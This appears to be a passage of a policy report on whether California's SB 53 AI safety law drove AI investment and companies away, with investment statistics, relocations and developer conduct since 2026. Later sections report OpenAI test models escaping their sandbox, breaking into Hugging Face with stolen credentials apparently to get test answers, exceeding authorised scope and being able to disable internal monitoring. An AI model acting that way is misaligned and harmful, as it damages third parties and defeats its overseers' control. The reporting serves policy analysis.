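California can still lose jobs later when a company moves its headquarters away. *Are Businesses Really Fleeing California*, in the business magazine Comstock's, describes an August 2024 Bay Area Council Economic Institute study of four companies that had left, including Tesla. California's share of the company's hiring fell by double digits at three of them and rose by less than 3 percent at the fourth.

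A larger study points to a smaller effect. *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* (Bohn, Neumark and colleagues, 2025), published by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a research organisation, examined moves between 2011 and 2021. Companies that moved their headquarters kept other branches in the state and did not appear to shrink them compared with companies that stayed. The findings are compatible, because a company can keep its Californian workforce steady while doing most of its new hiring elsewhere. The share of a company's jobs that are in California can also fall as the company grows, even if its headquarters stays there. An older PPIC study found that this share, for companies based in California, fell from 73 percent in 1996 to 67 percent in 2000, during a boom, and recovered to 70 percent by 2004.

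Bohn and colleagues estimate that California lost a net 1,250 headquarters over the decade, or 2.3 percent of the total, along with about 83,200 headquarters jobs. About 240 headquarters left in 2011 and over 400 in 2021, while the number arriving fell from almost 230 to just under 200. Vranich and Ohanian (2021), in *Why Company Headquarters Are Leaving California in Unprecedented Numbers*, also found that departures had accelerated. They blamed taxes, regulation, litigation, and the costs of labour and energy. But they had identified only 74 moves in the first half of 2021, according to the Hoover Institution, which published their work. PPIC's much higher count for the year suggests that lists of known departures miss many moves, probably those of small companies.

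Businesses also continued to leave after the pandemic. In 2023, 533 more businesses left California than arrived, according to federal figures reported in the Los Angeles Times' *As companies move out of state, is California's $4.25 trillion economy really...* (2026).

Regulation may be part of the explanation, since Bohn and colleagues found that departing headquarters tended to go to states with lower taxes and less regulation. But California's tax and regulatory burden had changed little over the decade, while most other states had reduced theirs by more. The departures therefore look more like a gradual loss to cheaper states than a reaction to any new California law.

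Texas also regulates business more heavily than its reputation suggests. Another PPIC study, described in the Los Angeles Times, counted words such as "shall" and "prohibited" in state regulations. The average business faced 3,700 such constraints in California, the most in the country, and about 2,900 in Texas, the fourth most. The national median was 1,400. These counts don't measure what the rules cost. The two states are further apart on taxes, with the Tax Foundation, a research group, ranking California 48th for tax competitiveness and Texas seventh.

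Relocations account for a small share of the companies a state gains and loses. Over the same decade, Bohn and colleagues counted 23,800 new headquarters in California and 16,500 closures, both far more than the net loss from moves. New headquarters start small, so they do not immediately replace the jobs that large companies take with them. But many leading AI developers are young companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both started in San Francisco. Founders' decisions about where to start AI companies may therefore matter more than established companies' decisions about where to put their headquarters.

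## Did AI investment, jobs or headquarters leave California after SB 53?

AI investment did not leave California after Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Companies based in the state raised 60 percent of American venture capital in 2025 and 81 percent in the first half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the increase, but California's share did not fall even with them excluded. No large developer is known to have moved its headquarters because of SB 53. There is much less evidence on jobs.

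These results are evidence only against predictions that a light safety law would drive the industry away. Investors who accepted SB 53 might have reacted differently to SB 1047, which could have led to blocked releases and unlimited damages.

### Investment since 2023

CalChamber opposed SB 1047 and, to show what California could lose, repeated three figures from the Encina study, which had concluded that much of the industry would close or leave. Those figures provide a baseline for comparison. Bay Area AI start-ups received $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the world total. Bay Area companies posted 59 percent of American AI job advertisements, and 32 of the Forbes AI 50, a list of promising private AI companies, were Californian.

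The investment figure closely matches the one of over $27 billion that *San Francisco is the epicenter for artificial intelligence* (Ballard, 2024) cites from Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding. Crunchbase's figure for 2025 is $126 billion, about 60 percent of the world total, according to TechBriefly (2026). The region's share of the number of deals, which a few giant investments affect less, also rose. It was 13 percent in 2022 and 17 percent in 2023, according to *The SF Bay Area Has Become The Undisputed Leader In AI Tech* (Crunchbase News, 2024), and 22 percent in 2025.

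The rise from 52.6 to 60 percent is inexact because the sources differ on worldwide AI funding in 2023. Crunchbase's newer report gives $65 billion, while the Chamber's figures imply about $52 billion. Crunchbase may have learned of more deals since or widened its definition of an AI company. If the Chamber's worldwide figure was too low but its Bay Area figure was right, the Bay Area's share in 2023 was 42 percent, and the increase since then was larger.

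Most of 2025 came before SB 53, so 2026 matters more. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reports figures from CB Insights, another data company, for the first nine months of the year. Investors put $495.5 billion into AI worldwide, and 46 percent of it went to two San Francisco companies, OpenAI ($132 billion) and Anthropic ($95 billion). Large investments in four other Bay Area companies (xAI, Waymo, Databricks and Safe Superintelligence) add about $53 billion and bring the share to 57 percent. This calculation mixes two providers' figures, but it leaves out every other company in the region, so the Bay Area's share in 2026 was very probably above the 2023 baseline.

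PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which opposed SB 1047, publish figures for all venture capital. California's share of the American total was 46.9 percent in 2023, 54.2 percent in 2024 and 62 percent in 2025, according to Axios (2026). A later yearbook from NVCA (2026) puts the state's 2025 share at 60 percent, or $191.2 billion out of $320 billion.

Californian companies raised more than $335 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire exodus?* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports a national total of $412.7 billion, 86 percent of which went to AI companies. California's share of the national total was therefore about 81 percent.

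The Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax or not, California still dominates venture funding* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that the state had raised $366 billion by August, "around 90%" of the national total. That cannot be right, because it implies a national total of $407 billion, less than PitchBook had counted by the end of June. The same article says California raised three times as much as all other states combined, which would make its share about 75%.

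### The effect of OpenAI and Anthropic

A handful of companies can change these shares a lot. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic $30 billion, xAI $20 billion and Waymo $16 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. The table excludes these investments from both the Californian and the national totals.

| Period and investments counted | California | United States | California's share |
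|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all | $191.2 billion | $320 billion | 60% |
| 2025, without OpenAI's $40 billion round | $151.2 billion | $280 billion | 54% |
| 2025, without the five companies that raised most | $131.2 billion | $260 billion | 50% |
| First half of 2026, all | $335 billion | $412.7 billion | 81% |
| First half of 2026, without OpenAI and Anthropic | $118 billion | $195.7 billion | 60% |
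| First half of 2026, also without xAI and Waymo | $82 billion | $159.7 billion | 51% |

The five companies in the third row are OpenAI, CoreWeave, xAI, Anthropic and Databricks, which together raised nearly $60 billion. CoreWeave is based in New Jersey, so the 50 percent figure for California's share is slightly too low. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, California's share was between 50 and 54 percent in 2025 and rose to about 60 percent in 2026.

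Most of that remaining increase disappears when xAI and Waymo are also removed. But removing only Californian companies necessarily lowers California's share. A fairer test would remove every large investment in every state, but the published totals do not allow it. Axios (2026) reports that deals of $100 million or more made up over 81 percent of the money in the first half of 2026, so only about $78 billion would remain to compare. The safest conclusion is that California kept at least half of the rest of the market.

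The 2026 figure without OpenAI and Anthropic may also be too low. The Los Angeles Times reported in August that the two companies accounted for half of California's $366 billion, or $183 billion, but the individual investments in them add up to $217 billion. Subtracting $183 billion instead would put California's share without them at 66 percent in the first half of the year.

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the few companies that must meet all of SB 53's duties for large developers, and they raised this money after the law took effect. If each spent $20 million a year on compliance, the cost would be less than 0.02 percent of what they raised. A cost that small would hardly affect an investor's decision, so the record totals are weak evidence of how investors would react to a much more expensive law.

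### New York, Texas and the newest companies

If SB 53 had pushed money out of California, New York and Texas would have been the most likely to gain. In 2025, California received 63 percent of American start-up funding, New York 11 percent and Texas 4 percent, according to Crunchbase figures in CryptoRank's *What's Fueling California's Record Run For Startup Funding?*. In the first half of 2026, Texas start-ups raised about $8.4 billion, which was 2 percent of the national total and one-fortieth of California's. New York start-ups had raised $27 billion by August, or about 6 percent.

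The falls in both states' shares are also misleading, because OpenAI and Anthropic enlarged the national total. Excluding the two companies from both periods, Texas's share changed little, from between 4.6 and 4.9 percent in 2025 to 4.3 percent in the first half of 2026.

Pre-seed funding, the small sums that founders raise when they start a company, is a better guide to where new companies form. Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* compares the second quarter of 2025, before SB 53, with the second quarter of 2026, after it. The data cover only start-ups that use Carta's software for managing company shares.

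| Share of US pre-seed funding | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 42.9% | 52% |
| New York | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Texas | Below New York | 9% |

The average pre-seed investment was only about $276,000 in 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot explain California's gain. But start-ups in Austin, Texas, raised an unusually high $227 million, up from $43 million a year earlier. Even if all of that increase had gone to founders who would otherwise have chosen California, California's loss would equal only about 12 percent of what its start-ups raised. The increase also comes from a single quarter, and a few large investments could have produced it.

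California's gain was entirely in the Bay Area, where pre-seed funding rose by 64 percent to $1.26 billion. Judging by Carta's figures, funding in the rest of the state fell by roughly half, from over $400 million to under $250 million. SB 53 applies equally in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it cannot explain the difference, which is probably due to AI companies' preference for being near one another.

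Probably none of these very young companies has trained a model above SB 53's threshold. Their choices are evidence about a broader version of the flight argument, in which founders treat a safety law as a warning of what California will do next. If many founders had reacted that way, California's share should have fallen, or at least stopped growing.

### Jobs, offices and tax revenue

The job figure from 2023 is harder to update, because the venture capital reports for 2025 and 2026 count dollars and deals, not employees. The original figure is also doubtful, because the Encina study gave a much lower one for the whole state. The best test would repeat one of these job counts with the same method, or compare payroll records for AI companies in California, New York and Texas. A new count of the Forbes list would be less useful, because it would give OpenAI the same weight as a company with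 50 employees.

Investment figures are a poor substitute for job data. PitchBook counts investment in the state where a company has its headquarters, but an AI developer may spend much of the money on computing power elsewhere. NVCA estimates that about 30 percent of AI investment in 2025 was "circular", meaning that cloud companies funded AI developers that are also their customers. The same amount of money would have paid far more salaries at an older kind of technology company. San Francisco's chief economist, Ted Egan, doubts that the new start-ups will affect the city's economy as much as earlier technology booms did, according to Newsbomb's *Η Silicon Valley… αλλάζει*.

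Office leasing tracks employment more closely, because companies rarely rent space they don't expect to fill. Teslarati reports that office vacancy in Silicon Valley had fallen for four quarters in a row, to 16.6 percent, and that AI companies accounted for over half of one large landlord's new leases. In San Francisco, AI start-ups have clustered in the Design District, a former industrial area where office rents were about $60 a square foot at the end of 2025, compared with more than $70 in the Financial District. The head of Together AI, which has its offices there, says several of his customers have moved in next door. Average apartment rents in San Francisco reached $5,500 a month in 2026, which the Los Angeles Times attributes to AI wealth.

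This is consistent with AI companies hiring in the Bay Area, but none of it measures employment. Vacancy also falls when existing employees return to the office.

The state budget is another indirect check, since several opponents of SB 1047 had predicted a loss of tax revenue. California's finance department had forecast a deficit of $12.6 billion for the fiscal year. By August 2026 the forecast was a surplus of $4.5 billion, partly because the AI boom had increased income tax on stock market gains. A fall in share prices could quickly reduce this revenue even if no company moved.

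### Which AI companies moved?

Several AI companies have moved a headquarters, a legal seat or senior staff since 2024, or are wrongly counted among those that left California:

- **xAI** became part of SpaceX on 2 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and has its head office there, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. But Exa's *X.AI Corp. Headquarters and Office Locations*, an online directory, still gives xAI's own headquarters as Palo Alto.
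- **Nous Research** announced in 2024 that it had begun moving its offices out of California because of SB 1047.
- **Palantir**, which sells data analysis and AI software, moved from Denver to the Miami area in February 2026. Fox Business' *AI giant Palantir moves its headquarters to Florida* calls this part of a "tech company exodus", but Palantir had left California in 2020, when its chief executive complained of a clash with Silicon Valley's values.
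- **Google** moved senior AI staff in the other direction. In 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs its AI research, and the head of an important coding project both moved to California. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that running laboratories on two continents had slowed decisions.
- **Kore.ai**, which makes AI agents for businesses, opened a "strategic headquarters" in the Bay Area in May 2026 to be nearer to customers and skilled staff, according to *Kore.ai Establishes Bay Area Strategic Headquarters* (2026). Its official headquarters is still in Orlando, Florida.
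- **Webenoid**, a small chatbot company, moved from Bengaluru to Sacramento for international recognition, according to The New Indian Express' *Malayali AI startup founder shifts headquarters from India to California*.

xAI is the closest thing to a departure among the developers that SB 53 covers. But Musk had announced SpaceX's own move to Texas, for unrelated reasons, more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53. The merger also did little to xAI's legal seat, because the record of the deal was a filing in Nevada, where xAI's holding company was probably already registered. Teslarati reports that Musk's companies have been taking more space in Palo Alto.

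Google's decision is the most informative case on the other side, because Google also has to comply with SB 53. It chose to concentrate its AI leadership in California rather than in London, where its DeepMind laboratory began. This doesn't show that Google liked the law, since SB 53 would have applied to its models in either place and so gave it no reason to prefer London.

Nous Research is the only company on the list that blamed a Californian AI safety bill, and that was before the veto of SB 1047. Kore.ai and Webenoid are much too small to be evidence about frontier developers. The list is also probably incomplete, since small companies get less press coverage than large ones and can move unnoticed.

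Data centres outside California, such as xAI's largest in Memphis, Tennessee, should be counted separately. Developers choose such sites mainly for their land and electricity, and SB 53 does not regulate computing clusters.

### Companies outside AI

California was losing headquarters long before SB 53. The Bay Area had a net loss of 156 between 2018 and 2024, according to International Business Times Australia's *Texas Dominates Corporate Relocations in 2026 as California Suffers Steep Headquarters Losses*. The article cites taxes, living costs, labour rules and a housing shortage as causes. Continuing losses would be evidence against the law only if they sped up.

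Buildremote's *Every Company Leaving California*, a private list, includes 207 departures from 2020 to April 2026, with a peak of 60 in 2021. The site counts at least 13 in 2025, in *13 Companies That Left California in 2025*, and at least nine in 2026. If all nine left in the first four months of the year, the 2026 rate was about twice the 2025 rate but less than half the 2021 rate. The list misses most moves, since its 2021 total is about a seventh of the Public Policy Institute of California's.

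Most of the companies in these reports are outside the AI industry. The Real Deal (2025) lists the restaurant chain In-N-Out, the oil company Chevron and the property site Realtor.com among the companies that left or announced a move. Doodle Labs makes radio links for drones, a product that SB 53 does not regulate. *Doodle Labs Exits L.A* (Luo, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the company was leaving for Texas, where it saw potential for field tests.

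A company that leaves California soon after a law takes effect may not be leaving because of it. Public Storage, which rents out storage units, announced its move to Texas in February 2026, weeks after a state law on storage rents took effect. Legislators had weakened that law from a price cap to a disclosure rule, much as SB 53 replaced SB 1047's liability with disclosure. The law may have played a part in the move, but the company had already been filling most of its new corporate jobs in Texas for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Storage is the latest company to leave California for Texas* (2026), and said it was moving for the talent there.

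### The billionaire tax

In 2026, a proposed tax gave California's billionaires a much stronger reason to leave than SB 53 did. Proposition 40, on the November ballot, would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on their wealth. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

Some billionaires had already left California. According to a Stanford University study cited by CBS News, they took about $540 billion with them, or 30 percent of the wealth of the state's billionaires. They included Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who left in the same period that Google moved its AI leaders to California.

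Someone with $10 billion could avoid paying $500 million under the proposed billionaire tax by living outside California. But a developer that left the state would still be subject to SB 53 if it kept its Californian customers.

The tax proposal also makes the investment figures harder to interpret. California's share rose in 2026 despite SB 53, the proposed tax and the price of housing, but if it had fallen, nobody could have told which of the three was responsible. Supporters of the tax, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, pointed out that venture funding had grown since the proposal appeared. Voters also approved Proposition 42, which bans such taxes in future, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. If fewer wealthy founders leave in 2027 while SB 53 stays in force, the tax is the likelier explanation for the 2026 departures.

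### How large an effect could the figures show?

California's share of American venture deals varies too much from year to year to reveal a small effect from SB 53. The share was 32.5 percent in 2015, 29.1 percent in 2023, 31.7 percent in 2024 and 31.5 percent in 2025. A one-year change of 2.6 percentage points, like the one from 2023 to 2024, is therefore normal. In a year with 15,352 deals, 2.6 points is about 400 deals, or 8 percent of California's total. SB 53 could have reduced the state's total by several hundred deals a year without producing an unusual result.

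Dollar figures are even less precise. California's share of venture dollars rose by 7.3 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, before SB 53 existed. In 2025, a change of that size would have been about $23 billion, nearly twice what all Texas companies raised that year, so only a very large outflow would stand out from such swings.

The San Francisco Public Press counted five large frontier developers when SB 53 passed, so the departure of one would be a 20 percent loss. With so few companies, the reasons for each move are more useful than a departure rate.

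There is also no good comparison group, because SB 53 applies to Texas developers that sell in California, and New York adopted a similar law three months later. The AI boom has helped California more than other states, so its share of investment might have risen even further without SB 53. Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, California companies received 60 percent of investment in the first half of 2026. If they would have received 65 percent without the law, it cost them about $10 billion in those six months. The figures don't rule out such a loss, but no investor is known to have cited SB 53 as a reason for withholding money.

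The figures also cover only about a year since the signing. A company that signed a ten-year office lease in 2024 may have good reason to leave but still be in San Francisco in 2026. A founder who gave up on training a frontier model because of the law would not appear in counts of deals, leases or departures. SB 53 gives few founders reason to give up, because it largely spares small companies. SB 1047 would have been more likely to discourage founders from starting.

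## How have AI developers behaved since SB 53 took effect?

No developer is publicly known to have withheld a model from Californians since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Meta has continued to publish open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some work because of security problems, not the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In 2024 it had predicted that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of the state.

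### Releases in 2026

A developer could not easily withdraw a model from California unnoticed, because it would have to turn away Californian customers or exclude them in its terms of use, as Meta excluded people in the European Union. No developer is known to have done either. SB 53 gives developers little reason to withdraw a model, since they can release new ones without waiting for approval.

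OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, about five weeks after the law took effect. Critics complained that the company had released the model with too few safeguards, not that it had delayed the release in California.

Meta warned in 2024 that liability would lead developers to keep their models closed. In August 2026 it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, the Hindustan Times reported. The release is limited evidence against that warning, because SB 53 covers a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and a company can publish a small model while keeping its best one closed. Meta's warning was also about responsibility for modified copies, which SB 53 does not impose, so its releases under SB 53 can't show what it would have done under SB 1047.

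Some work slowed down. In August OpenAI paused part of its work on a new model, Astra, which it thought might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations in September, according to AFP. Reuters reported that it then shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

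These delays followed incidents in which the two companies' own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and they are not an effect of SB 53. The law does require OpenAI to follow its published safety framework, so OpenAI could owe a penalty if it ignored a promise to stop. But OpenAI wrote that framework and may loosen it.

### Compliance and the first alleged violation

SB 53 gave legal force to the safety frameworks that most large developers already published voluntarily. A developer must now review its framework at least once a year and avoid misleading statements about whether it complies. The framework must cover the company's internal governance, its response to safety incidents and the risks of using its models internally, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains.

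A company can meet these requirements without making its older policies binding. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary document. A company that does this can weaken the voluntary policy without changing the one that SB 53 enforces. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 did not prevent these changes, though it may have made them more visible.

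In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", the first time it had given a model that rating. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

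OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. It also admitted having no definitive test for this kind of independence and relying on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, read the same documents and wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

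The dispute exposes a weakness in letting developers write their own rules, because a company can later argue about what it meant. It can call a change a clarification and so avoid admitting either that it changed the rule, which SB 53 would require it to justify, or that it broke the old one.

The case also bears on how much the law slows developers down. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI should have held back a major product until it had added the safeguards. OpenAI released it on schedule, and no penalty has become public. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

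Developers' incident reports are not public either. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027, so people outside the government can't tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported. Early in the year, the office had no official reporting system and gave developers contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

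There also seems to be no public figure for what compliance costs. OpenAI's complaint about "great cost" concerned its own security measures. As an invented example, if SB 53's paperwork took 20 full-time employees at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year. Even ten times that would be small for a company that raises tens of billions of dollars.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from trying. The test environment could reach the internet only through a service that fetched software packages. KQED reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and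 datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible.

SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state, because the attack caused no death, injury or catastrophe. Developers may have to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring even if it causes no such harm, but not if this happens during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. KQED concludes that this exception covered OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. Even without the exception, OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

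The gap is serious because one of SB 53's main purposes is to collect evidence. Ziosi and co-authors describe the law as a way to learn about AI risks before deciding on stricter rules. Yet the public learned about the year's best-documented incident because the victim announced it and OpenAI then chose to explain it. Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but thought more work remained.

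### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law. Bonta sued on 16 November.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems, violating the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also calls the testing a public nuisance, arguing that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. Neither claim depends on SB 53 being in force, although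 a state can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

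The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately. The other remedies could hurt OpenAI more. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a court to order changes in how it operates.

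The suit weakens two competitiveness arguments. Supporters of safety laws had claimed that clear rules would give companies legal certainty, but OpenAI faces a major lawsuit over an incident it apparently did not have to report under SB 53. Opponents had treated SB 1047 as creating a new danger that a court could restrict a developer's work before a catastrophe. Bonta is seeking such an order under older, more general laws, which would still apply if California repealed SB 53.

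### OpenAI's request and the audit laws

On 21 August, a month after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law.

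OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would probably not cover the case of another OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes agents that OpenAI later found could disable its internal monitoring, and the definition would probably not cover those either.

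Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls OpenAI's request a change of emphasis. This is more accurate than reports of a complete reversal, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom never named SB 53. In 2026 the company had begun promoting what it called "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become the basis for a national standard. It still wanted a single set of national rules, but now treated state laws as a step towards them.

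OpenAI and Anthropic also backed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out AI audits that assess compliance with state law. These auditors may not check their own earlier work or have an interest in the company that would impair their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at that company for the subject of the audit.

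Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that an audit may help a company reduce its liability for harm. Supporting the bills therefore required little of OpenAI and Anthropic and could benefit them in court. Wiener predicted in February that audit requirements might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast. Newsom revived part of the idea himself seven months later, but did not make audits compulsory.

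### Why did OpenAI ask for a stricter law?

OpenAI may have been willing to accept more regulation because it found SB 53 easy to follow, but that would not explain why it asked in August. It had been subject to the law for almost eight months by then, and it had a safety framework before the law required one, so it could have predicted the burden in 2025. The monitoring it proposed would also be much more burdensome than SB 53's paperwork. OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute".

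The attack better explains the timing. OpenAI had just learned that its models could escape a test and harm another company, and it had already started paying for stronger controls. It also faced angry politicians and worried investors, and asking for regulation was one way to show them it took the problem seriously. OpenAI's narrow definition suggests that it was responding to this attack rather than to the loss of control over AI in general.

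Some observers suspect that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. Darren Kimura, a technology executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argued that OpenAI could absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than its rivals. If monitoring costs $100 million a year and OpenAI already pays for it, a law requiring it would cost OpenAI nothing extra but could cost a rival without such a system $100 million a year. OpenAI would have this incentive even if it believed the danger was real.

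The protection it would gain depends on which companies the new duty covers. If the duty applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, most of the affected rivals would be companies like Google and Meta, which can easily afford it. If it applied to every frontier developer, it could keep out a start-up that had just raised enough money for its first large model. That start-up would have a good competitiveness argument against the change, better than most start-ups had against SB 1047, whose $100 million threshold excluded them.

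The attack is the most convincing explanation for the timing, while the low cost of SB 53 and the possible burden on rivals made the decision easier. OpenAI's request is hard to reconcile with its 2024 forecast that safety rules would drive engineers away, because a company that expected this would be unlikely to ask its home state for more of them. But OpenAI asked for monitoring and cybersecurity, not for SB 1047's liability or its ban on unreasonably risky releases, so it did not concede that its objections to that bill were wrong.

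### Who still opposes state rules?

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that had opposed SB 53, also opposed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could make regulation more fragmented. The objection has some merit, since Illinois has separate rules for the audits it will require from 2028. But an auditor can probably satisfy both states by following the stricter rule on each point, and a developer that never hires an auditor has no extra cost in California.

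The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to another bill, SB 947, which bars employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the Chamber complained of broad definitions and compliance problems. Newsom signed the bill anyway. SB 947 affects many ordinary employers, whereas SB 53 affects a handful of AI developers, which may help explain why business groups continued to resist state AI laws after OpenAI had softened its position.

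President Trump still cited Chinese competition as a reason to develop AI faster and called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", CalMatters reports. In late September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary accord with him on internal safety controls. Anthropic and OpenAI thus supported both state laws and federal self-regulation in the same month. These positions are compatible if the companies wanted to appear to favour safety everywhere, but the accord gives the federal government a reason not to write the binding national rules that OpenAI had requested.

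Companies and investors have also paid for political campaigns on the issue. In 2025, Meta set up a fund to resist AI regulation. In August that year, Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million, the Wall Street Journal reported. The network argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American AI and help China. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but his support is in tension with the company's request for a stricter Californian law. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

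### What could replace SB 53?

Newsom's experts proposed much more extensive changes than OpenAI did. After the attacks, he had ordered agencies to recommend changes to state law, including a broader definition of reportable incidents. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which he published on 18 November. The table compares them with the current law and OpenAI's request.

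| Subject | SB 53 | OpenAI's request, August | State recommendations, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in training | Developers assess risks from internal use | Developers monitor them for serious incidents | Outsiders test them throughout development |
| Incidents covered | Mostly those causing death, injury or catastrophe | Monitoring for break-ins that expose a third party's confidential data | Broader reporting |
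| Safety standards | Each developer chooses its own | Stronger cybersecurity | The state sets a minimum |
| Shutdown | No requirement | Not requested | Developers must be able to shut models down, and the state may order it in an emergency |
| AI that designs its successor | No limit | Not requested | The state may cap its development and use |

These proposals would bring back the shutdown capability and outside checks that SB 1047 contained, and the emergency power and the cap on self-improving AI would go beyond that bill. The legislature would have to pass them, and because Newsom leaves office in January 2027, his successor will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

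The cap could also give developers a new reason to leave California. Leaving does little to free a company from SB 53, but the state might struggle to limit experiments that a company's staff carry out in Texas, especially if the resulting model never reaches Californian customers. A developer that wanted to use AI to design its next model could then avoid the cap by moving its researchers.
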